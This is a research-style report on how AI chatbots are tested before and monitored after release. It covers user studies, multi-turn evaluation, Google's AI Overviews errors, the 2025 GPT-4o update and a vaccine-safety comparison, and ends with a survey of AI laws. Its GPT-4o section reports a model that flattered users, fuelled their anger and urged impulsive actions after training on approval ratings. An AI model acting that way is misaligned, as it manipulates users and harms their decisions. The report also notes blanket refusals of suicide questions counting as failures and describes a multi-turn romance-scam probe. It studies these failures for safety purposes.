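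Much of the information was lost during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. More information was lost when users chose from the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

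Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A larger standard test would not have predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated users did better than real people and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the real participants.

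The three models are well behind today's best, and the participants were only imagining that they were ill. Newer models may ask better questions when a user leaves something out. But a developer would have to test with people again to find out, since the problem did not show up in the first tests with exam questions or simulated patients.

Studies with people can be small when the failure is common. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a success rate of about a third is roughly 4 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between how well the models did alone and how well people did using them. Studies of this size are far too small for rare failures. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 responses with no failures, 50 times as many as each group gave.

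User studies also measure small groups imprecisely. Bean and colleagues matched each of their four groups to the make-up of the UK's adult population, which helps the results apply to the country as a whole. But a minority with 5% of the population would then provide about 30 of the 600 responses, and the margin of error for that minority would be about 17 points. To learn how well a chatbot serves people over 80, for example, a developer would have to recruit many more of them than a representative sample would include.

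### Testing whole conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations based on the company's own experience, says that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Some failures appear only after several messages. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a model that responds well to the first message "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

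In one of Anthropic's examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with secure finances. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the test that Anthropic recommends for such cases. A second model plays the user and reacts to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

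Scoring whole conversations instead of single messages can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad reply to each of the first four messages and a 1 in 5 chance at the fifth. Testing only first messages would give a failure rate of 0.1%, while testing whole conversations would give about 20%. Even without escalation, a 1% chance of a bad reply to each message gives a five-message conversation nearly a 5% chance of failing.

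A developer could reasonably use single replies to estimate how often ordinary users encounter a problem, and whole conversations to find out what a persistent user can get the model to do. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several further turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts for ChatGPT, but they were forecasting average failure rates in everyday use, where few people spend five messages steering a model towards a scam.

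Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for grant applicants, also suggests rough minimums of 100 distinct cases for a complex multi-turn test and 1,000 for a simpler single-turn test. By the rule of three, if no case fails, tests of those sizes show only that the failure rate is below 3% and 0.3% respectively. They are large enough to compare models or find a common fault, but far too small to rule out a rare one.

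The same guidance recommends testing across regions and languages, because slang, cultural norms and crisis services differ from place to place. If a researcher divided 100 conversations evenly among ten languages, a language with no failures in its ten conversations could still have a failure rate as high as 26%. A researcher who wants a separate result for each language therefore needs at least 100 conversations in each.

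Simulated users make conversation tests affordable, but Bean and colleagues' results give strong reason to use them carefully. Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and tells researchers to check them against real use where possible. If simulated users describe their problems more clearly than real people do, the test will overstate the model's safety, and running more simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

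### People in a mental-health crisis

An ordinary test may measure the wrong thing for some users. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but someone with suicidal thoughts may need an empathetic answer and help reaching another person. Anthropic therefore treats a blanket refusal as a failure. For these users, the developer needs different standards for judging answers as well as different prompts.

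OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was still working to establish better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In October 2025 it updated the model after working with more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted.

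The results varied by problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports how often the answers followed OpenAI's rules in tests before and after the update:

| Subject of the prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% |

A single average from OpenAI would have concealed how much worse the model did on psychosis than on suicide. The "before" figures may exaggerate how bad the earlier answers were, because OpenAI had also extended its rules, and an answer that was acceptable under the old rules could fail under the new ones. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the company widened the range of cases that need a special response and planned to include them in safety tests of future models.

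Random sampling is as poor at finding such problems as it was at finding the hypothetical fault in Burmese. If one in 1,000 of the chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users were in a mental-health crisis, and the chatbot gave one in 100 of these users a harmful answer, 12,000 people would get a harmful answer that week. A test with 10,000 random users would have a 90% chance of missing the fault, while 1,000 tests that realistically represent users in crisis would almost certainly reveal it.

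Those tests are hard to make realistic. Developers can't recruit people in a crisis and expose them to a model that may harm them. Logs of real conversations would provide authentic cases, but they are highly private and may leave out temporary chats. Developers therefore rely mostly on experts to write the cases and judge the answers, so the quality of the results is limited by how well those experts know the way distressed people talk to a chatbot.

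Some users never state that they are in danger. In its account of how ChatGPT uses context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in ordinary conversation, and calls recognising them a difficult, long-term problem. To account for these users, developers need to test whole conversations in which most messages are unrelated to the danger.

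### Users under 18

Developers can also respond to a varied audience by giving different groups different products. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls in September. A month later, *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described a system OpenAI was building to predict which users are under 18 and direct them to a more protected version of ChatGPT.

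Separate versions can make users safer, but they require more testing. The developer has to test the protected version with teenagers, the adult version with adults, and each version with the people assigned to it by mistake. It also has to test the system that assigns them. Suppose 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users were under 18 and the system recognised 95% of them. Five million would still get the adult version, where they would make up slightly less than 0.5% of users. Random testing of that version would need more than 6 million tests to bound the failure rate for these teenagers at 1 in 10,000. Adults assigned to the protected version by mistake may be refused information that they have good reason to ask for.

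### When one small test is enough

Separate tests for every group would be wasteful if results from one group usually hold for the others. The joint exercise gives this objection some support. Overall results for the two models were within 10 to 15% of English, which is fairly consistent given that nobody had designed them to behave identically in ten languages. A developer deciding whether a model's safeguards work at all could learn most of what it needed from tests in English.

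Small tests also seem to rank models well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, although some respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The test was therefore useful for choosing between models, but it overstated some of their failure rates. Similarly, Sheahan and Carroll found that two very different tests ranked 11 models in almost the same order.

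The results of Bean and colleagues' exam questions did not transfer even in this limited sense, probably because the questions left out the user, and much of the failure came from what users typed and how they read the replies. Results seem to transfer best when the fault lies in the model's answer to a clear request and the groups make similar requests. They transfer badly when a group uses the system differently or when the right answer depends on who is asking.

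A developer can check this with a small test in each group before paying for a large one. If 85% of answers are acceptable in English, about 250 prompts in each language would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75% in another. It could then use a full set of prompts for each language that differs and combine the rest. How many large tests it needs would depend on how many groups differ, which may be far fewer than it can name.

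This shortcut works only for common failures. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 tests for one group and 2 in 10,000 for another, the developer would need about 240,000 tests per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. That is eight times as many as it would need to bound a group's rate at 1 in 10,000 if it saw no failures. For rare and severe harms, the developer would do better to give each vulnerable group its own quota of tests from the start than to wait for proof that the group's failure rate is different.

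## How soon failures were found after release, and at what cost

Some failures will get past a developer's tests, however carefully it divides them among groups of users. Monitoring can make up for the missing tests only if someone notices a failure soon after release and can undo it before it does much harm. Whether that happens depends heavily on the kind of failure, as two AI products and a vaccine show.

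### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google announced that it was bringing AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its ordinary search results, to everyone in the US. It had already tested the feature with red-teamers, samples of typical searches and a proportion of live traffic. Within about two weeks, people were sharing absurd answers on social media.

Google then explained how some of these errors arose. Almost nobody had ever asked the search engine "How many rocks should I eat?", and few websites covered the subject. The overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Other overviews drew on jokes in discussion forums, which led to the advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

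The tests missed these answers mainly because they did not include the searches that triggered them. A larger sample of typical searches would have included very few of them, since many people asked these questions only after the release, some apparently to provoke a mistake. A red-teamer could have thought of asking a silly question without millions of users, though Google's statement that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature" is true of novel searches in general.

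The public noticed quickly because anyone can see that eating rocks is bad advice. But Google says that many of the screenshots people shared were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about depression and smoking during pregnancy. Google could check its own records, but outsiders could only repeat the search, and they might get a different answer if Google had since fixed the system.

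Google kept the feature running and made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, used satire less as a source, and limited its use of forum posts where they might mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of searches and tightened the rules for health searches.

No one seems to have measured the harm. Google reports that it found a violation of its content policies, which cover harmful and obscene material, on fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. A question that a million people ask counts only once, so this is not a failure rate per search. Up to about 140 of every billion unique queries could have produced a violation, but far more people might have seen one. Google also says that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it already displayed above search results,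 but it gives no accuracy figure for either.

### Wrong answers that look reasonable

Outsiders took much longer to measure the less obvious errors. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (November 2025) covered 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. When an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent 33% of the time. In many of those cases, at least one of the two was presumably wrong or incomplete, so matching a snippet's accuracy may be a low standard.

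The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test Google's AI overviews with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test AI models. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports that 85% of the overviews were right in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. At more than 5 trillion searches a year, the article says, this means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour (9% of about 570 million hourly searches is 51 million). But the calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question, so the true figure is probably much lower. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors, and Oumi's automated grader can also make mistakes.

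An error rate of 9% is still about 600,000 times the maximum rate Google gave for policy violations. Both figures can be correct, because a wrong date or name doesn't violate content policy, so a company that monitored only violations would miss almost all of these errors.

Users are also poorly placed to find these failures. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the overviews became more accurate between Oumi's two tests but also harder to check, as the share of correct answers whose cited pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a smaller problem, with cited pages failing to support 11% of the 98,020 separate claims it examined.

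Health errors matter more than wrong dates. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors specified what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Google's AI overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, despite the limits Google had added in 2024. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and 89% of the lost points were for omissions.

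For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific claim that would be wrong or potentially harmful, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Among overviews that passed a general check for factual errors, 28% made a claim that the doctors had warned against. A monitor that looks for errors in general could therefore miss many that a doctor would recognise.

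Overviews did better on emergencies, recommending care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases and failing to do so in about 21. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, but the main results hardly changed when the researchers kept only the shorter ones. They advise against treating the scores as absolute measures of quality.

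These studies do not show how long any particular error went unnoticed, because Google has changed the underlying model since 2024. They do show that a feature can have a very large audience for more than two years and still make mistakes that its users seldom report. Such mistakes can also lead to legal liability. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

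### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

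OpenAI had checked the update in four ways:

- offline evaluations, which run the model on stored prompts to measure skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as its personality;
- safety evaluations, mostly of what a malicious user could do with the model, with some on subjects such as suicide and health;
- hands-on use by expert testers; and
- a trial in which a small number of users got the new version.

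The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Sycophancy was common, but no release test measured it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. If the model was sycophantic in 5% of conversations, a tester who scored 100 conversations for sycophancy would have had a 99.4% chance of finding at least one example, while scoring a million conversations only for mathematics, coding and dangerous instructions would have found none.

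A trial with more users might have made matters worse. Suppose 52% of users preferred the new version because it flattered them. With 1,000 users, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the result would be inconclusive. With 100,000, it is about 0.3 points, and the developer would have had convincing evidence for a harmful update. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its trials use the same kind of rating to judge a model, so this one partly tested whether the model had learned to win approval.

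OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which eased much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company needed about three days from the start of the release to recognise the failure, and about two more to remove it.

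Nobody has published a measure of the harm. If the model's encouragement had led one in a million of its 500 million weekly users to make a damaging decision, that would be 500 people, some of whom may have rated the conversation highly.

OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It withdrew the update after five days, which ended users' exposure but also means that the effects of a year's exposure will remain unknown.

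The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts' impressions. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release on the basis of such impressions, even when the numbers look good. How much this will help depends on how often experts feel uneasy about a harmless update. GPT-4o had received five major updates in a year, and OpenAI has not said what its testers felt about the others. If they had doubts about all five, their doubts about this one were weak evidence that it was harmful.

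OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, which made useful reports from users less likely.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the US, reached the market after trials in which 10,054 infants received it and 4,633 did not. Five of the vaccinated infants and one of the others developed intussusception, an obstruction in which part of the bowel folds into the next. The difference was not statistically significant, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

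The RotaShield trials were too small to detect a harm this rare. The vaccinated group contained 68% of the infants, so if the vaccine had no effect, there was a 39% chance that at least five of the six cases would fall in that group. Later studies put the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000, so the vaccine would have caused only about one extra case in the trials.

The trials still helped health agencies know what to look for. The maker listed the obstruction in the package insert as a possible side effect, and guidance for doctors included a request to report cases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licensed the vaccine on 31 August 1998, also required the maker to pay for a follow-up study in northern California.

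The first reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination reached the national system for vaccine side effects in December 1998. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, date the start of their investigation to 27 May 1999, about nine months after the vaccine's release, when there were nine cases. By early July there were 15, and on 16 July, seven weeks after the investigation began, CDC recommended that doctors temporarily stop giving the vaccine.

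The number of reports alone would not have shown that the vaccine caused intussusception. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June 1999. Counting one week of observation after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years. Before the vaccine, hospitals in New York State treated 51 cases of intussusception per 100,000 infant-years. At that rate, about 15 infants would have developed it within a week of a dose by chance alone. The system had received 11 reports of cases within that period.

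The timing of the cases was more suspicious than their number. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after the first of the three doses. In the previous eight years, the reporting system had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine. CDC also knew that doctors do not report every case, so the true number might be much higher than 11. Early data from California and Minnesota also suggested a link to the vaccine.

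CDC acknowledged that none of this was conclusive. But more data would arrive within months, and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so American infants would lose little protection in the meantime.

Firm proof came from studies that did not rely on doctors to send in reports. Murphy and colleagues searched hospital records in 19 states and compared 429 infants who had the obstruction with 1,763 healthy ones. They found that the odds of an obstruction were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after a first dose, and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The maker withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

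By the end of that year, the reporting system had received 112 reports of obstructions that began before mid-August, and investigators had confirmed 98, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, CDC's later account. Some of the 98 infants would have fallen ill without the vaccine. Most cases follow a dose within days, and vaccination largely stopped in July, so doctors had probably seen many of these infants before the warning but reported them only afterwards. Early in a release, reports may therefore be few partly because nobody has asked for them.

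All of the first 15 infants recovered, but eight needed surgery to unfold the bowel and another lost 18 centimetres of it.

### Larger trials and a smaller risk

The FDA required much larger trials of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each with more than 60,000 infants. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the design of the RotaTeq trial, which enrolled about 70,000 infants at over 500 sites in 11 countries. Three of its four authors worked for Merck, the vaccine's maker.

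The vaccine trial's designers planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants, half of whom would receive a placebo. At the normal rate of intussusception, they expected only eight cases across both groups. An independent board compared the groups throughout and could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccinated group had significantly more cases. The vaccine would pass if the trial ran to completion and the 95% upper limit on the relative risk was at most 10.

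In simulations of these rules, a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of passing. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% or 91% chance of being stopped early, depending on which RotaShield study the pattern came from.

Both vaccines passed their pre-licensing trials. The Sentinel Initiative's *Mini Sentinel PRISM Rotavirus and Intussusception Report*, from an FDA surveillance programme, gives the relative risk of intussusception in the RotaTeq trial as 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Although the trial was one of the largest ever held before a vaccine was licensed, its result was compatible with both half the risk and six times the risk.

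Surveillance later found that both vaccines carried a small risk of intussusception. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants. Live Science's *Rotavirus Vaccine Linked to Serious Intestinal Disorder in Infants* reports that one large US study of RotaTeq found 1.5 per 100,000. At that rate, the roughly 35,000 vaccinated infants in the trial would have had about half an extra case on average. By the rule of three, a trial would need 200,000 vaccinated infants for a 95% chance of including even one extra case, and many more to distinguish it from naturally occurring cases.

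Monitoring after release detected risks that the trials could not, but only after years of use and hundreds of thousands of vaccinations. American doctors began giving RotaTeq in 2006. Researchers who checked linked vaccination and hospital records up to February 2010 found no increase in risk, and it took a study of 1.2 million doses to detect one. Australian researchers had seen signs of a risk in data that ended in December 2008.

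### The cost of withdrawing a useful product

When CDC suspended RotaShield, rotavirus was killing an estimated 600,000 children under five a year worldwide, but only 20 to 40 in the US. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged that the American decision might not suit places where the disease did more damage. Many public-health experts wanted to study RotaShield in poorer countries, but Yen and colleagues report that no such studies took place because some of those countries were reluctant to test a product the US had withdrawn. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a review of the field, new vaccines took another eight years of research to reach the market.

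The later vaccines show what was at stake. Yen and colleagues compare the outcomes for one year's births, followed to the age of five:

| Country | Rotavirus deaths prevented | Deaths from intussusception caused | Hospital stays prevented | Hospital stays caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 663 | 2 | 11,551 | 41 |
| Brazil | 640 | 3 | 69,572 | 55 |
| US | 14 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 53,444 | 35 to 166 |

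RotaShield's extra risk of intussusception, 1 in 10,000, was about three to five times the risk measured for these vaccines in Mexico. If it had worked as well there as they did, it would still have prevented 663 deaths while causing between 5 and 10. The balance would have been less favourable where few children can reach a surgeon, because intussusception can kill without prompt treatment.

The case that withdrawing RotaShield led to deaths is strong, but the number of deaths is much less certain. Poor countries might not have been able to afford the vaccine, and nobody knows how well it would have worked there. Even the later vaccines spread slowly, and by May 2016, ten years after RotaTeq's American licence, 81 countries had introduced one. Still, preventing even 1% of rotavirus deaths over the eight years would have saved 48,000 lives.

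OpenAI had an easier decision in 2025 than CDC had with RotaShield, because it could restore the previous version of GPT-4o. RotaShield had no predecessor to return to. No user lost access to a chatbot when OpenAI reversed its update, and most probably preferred the old version. A developer that withdrew the only medical assistant available in some language would be in a position closer to CDC's, and those who lost the service might not be the people it had harmed.

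### What medicine monitors and what AI developers can see

| | AI Overviews | GPT-4o update | RotaShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the tests missed the failure | They left out the searches that caused it | They did not measure it | It was too rare for the trials |
| Who noticed | The public | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback | Doctors and health agencies |
| From release to discovery | Two weeks at most | Three days | Nine months |
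| From discovery to remedy | About a week for the first repairs | Two days | Seven weeks |
| Known harm | Not measured | Not measured | 98 confirmed cases, some of them natural |

The AI companies' failures were found sooner than RotaShield's, but they were also easier to notice. People could recognise absurd advice at a glance, and they saw the flattery in ordinary conversations. RotaShield harmed about one infant in 10,000, and the harm looked the same as a natural illness. No AI developer has publicly shown that it could find a harm like that in nine months.

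Several things helped American health agencies. Manufacturers had to pass on every side-effect report they received, although the law only encouraged doctors to report. Intussusception has a clear definition, and X-rays confirmed all of the first 15 cases. The New York hospital data supplied a background rate, the number of cases to expect without the vaccine. Some health organisations kept vaccination and hospital records for the same children, so researchers could count illnesses that nobody had reported.

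AI developers have other advantages. ChatGPT's logs can show what the model wrote to a user and when, whereas a vaccine report may lack even the number of people vaccinated. A developer can compare two versions of a model on randomly chosen users, as OpenAI did, and can replace a hosted model for everyone in about a day. It can also search millions of old conversations for a fault once someone describes it.

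Developers mostly lack a background rate for the harms that matter. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people has a particular mental-health crisis each year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Among 500 million users, about 685 would have one during the five days of the GPT-4o update. If the developer knew this figure and could count every case, an increase of 10%, or 68 people, would probably stand out from chance variation. If it heard about only 1% of cases, it would expect seven reports, and the same increase would add less than one. A newspaper that found 50 users in crisis that week would have no evidence about the cause.

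Timing would help less with a chatbot than it did with RotaShield. An infant receives a vaccine on a few known days, so a cluster of illnesses in the following week suggests a link. Many people use a chatbot every day, so almost anything that happens to them will happen soon after a conversation. But an update has a known release date and, if it is withdrawn, a known end date. In Mexico and Australia, researchers compared each child's risk soon after vaccination with the same child's risk at other times. A developer could similarly compare the same users' risk before, during and after an update, without needing a national background rate.

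That would work for harms that appear in the conversations, such as growing distress, but it would miss harms that don't. Someone who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may never mention it again. The developer's logs would contain the advice, but only the hospital would have a record of what happened next.

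## What should trigger a legal duty to test

The maker of RotaShield had to test the vaccine before the FDA would license it, regardless of how many infants would receive it. Chatbot developers in the EU and the US don't need such a licence, so legislators have had to decide which AI systems safety rules should cover. Some laws apply once a service has a certain number of users. Others depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, how much money the developer makes, or what kind of product it sells.

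| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Before or after release | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Risk assessment and outside audit every year | After, and before some new features | ChatGPT's duties start in January 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Launch or major change; also 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | Safety assessment, with a report to the authorities | Both | In force since 15 July 2026 |
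| California AI Transparency Act | Until September 2026, over 1 million monthly users; now any public system | Labels on AI-made media and a tool for checking them | From release | In force without the threshold |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the Commission | Model evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | Both | These duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations in training; the fullest duties also need revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and incident reports | Both | In force since January 2026 |
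| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Both | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws specifies how many tests to run or sets a maximum failure rate. A regulator who wanted to apply the H/N rule would still have to choose H.

### Laws that count users

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT came under these rules as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The company will have to assess and reduce risks, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

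Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this designation. The designation requires OpenAI to pay for an outside audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the risk assessment will cover. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that this figure counts only people who used its search function. Many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. Even without that argument, they expect the assessment to examine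 how the underlying model affects the information users get. But if the Commission took a narrow view, the assessment might leave out a long conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusion without searching the web.

China sets a much lower threshold. Its final rules on human-like AI services require a safety assessment when a service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools.

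User numbers are only one trigger. A provider must also carry out an assessment when it launches a service or adds a human-like feature, when new technology changes the service significantly, or when there is a risk to national security or the public interest. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins interprets the launch requirement as a duty to finish the assessment before launch. App stores must check that a service has done its assessment, so a provider that skipped it could have trouble reaching the public.

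The assessment must cover the number of users, how long they use the service and how old they are. A provider has no such data before launch, which is a good reason to require a second assessment once people are using the product. The provider must also show how it recognises and responds to users in extreme distress. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can order a provider to repeat an inadequate assessment.

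The maximum fine under the rules themselves is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for a violation that harms someone's life or health. Thorough testing would probably cost more than that, so the authorities' power to shut down a service matters more than the fine.

It is too early to tell whether the assessments find many faults. IBTimes UK's *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or suspended companion features within about two weeks of the rules taking effect, instead of immediately redesigning them. They may have been responding mainly to the ban on encouraging emotional dependence, since large companies could afford an assessment. The depth of testing is also unsettled. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics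 Standardization Institute says China still needs to develop supporting standards.

California, by contrast, has dropped the user threshold from its AI Transparency Act. The Act requires developers to label images, video and audio made with their systems and to offer the public a tool for checking where such media came from, but it does not require safety tests. The original text, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, covered systems that were publicly accessible in California and had over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. Those visitors or users did not have to be in California, whereas the DSA counts only people in the EU.

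A California Assembly analysis gives the act's starting date as 2 August 2026. On 30 September, the amendment SB 1000 removed the threshold. The act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

### Laws that count something else

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce any serious risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

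Reach is also a criterion in the AI Act. The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ operations. One of these is a high impact on the EU market because of the model's reach. This impact is presumed once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

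A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 explains how developers can comply. It calls for a full risk assessment before a model reaches the market and monitoring of its use afterwards. Developers that sign it also agree to run lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, which can depend on training computation, elapsed time or the number of people with access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The act as adopted gave the Commission power to fine developers of these models from August 2026.

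California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. According to a California Legislature analysis, their main duties are to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including sending the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. This requirement could have applied to the model behind the Hugging Face incident, even though OpenAI never planned to release it.

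SB 53 depends heavily on what each company promises in its framework. Edwards (2025) notes in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* that the law does not require safety tests. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required a yearly outside audit of whether developers were following their own safety rules, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

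New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. Neither law sets a minimum number of users a developer must have before it applies.

Other laws base this duty on what a product does. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require a safety assessment from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). In California, SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state has also begun to build the auditing industry that SB 53's drafters thought was missing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes one law that sets up a framework for independent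 AI audits and another that creates a register of auditors.

### Users a developer does not have yet

A developer can't count a new product's users before releasing it. The EU's Digital Services Act adds a further delay, because it averages the count over six months and gives a service four months to comply after it is designated.

Suppose a new chatbot's number of users in the EU grows by 20% a month. When its six-month average reaches 45 million, it will have about 68 million users that month. If the Commission designated it that day, it would have about 140 million users when the duties began, more than three times the threshold.

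ChatGPT's designation took longer than this. OpenAI's count covered the six months to the end of March 2026, the Commission acted five months later, and the duties start in January 2027. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

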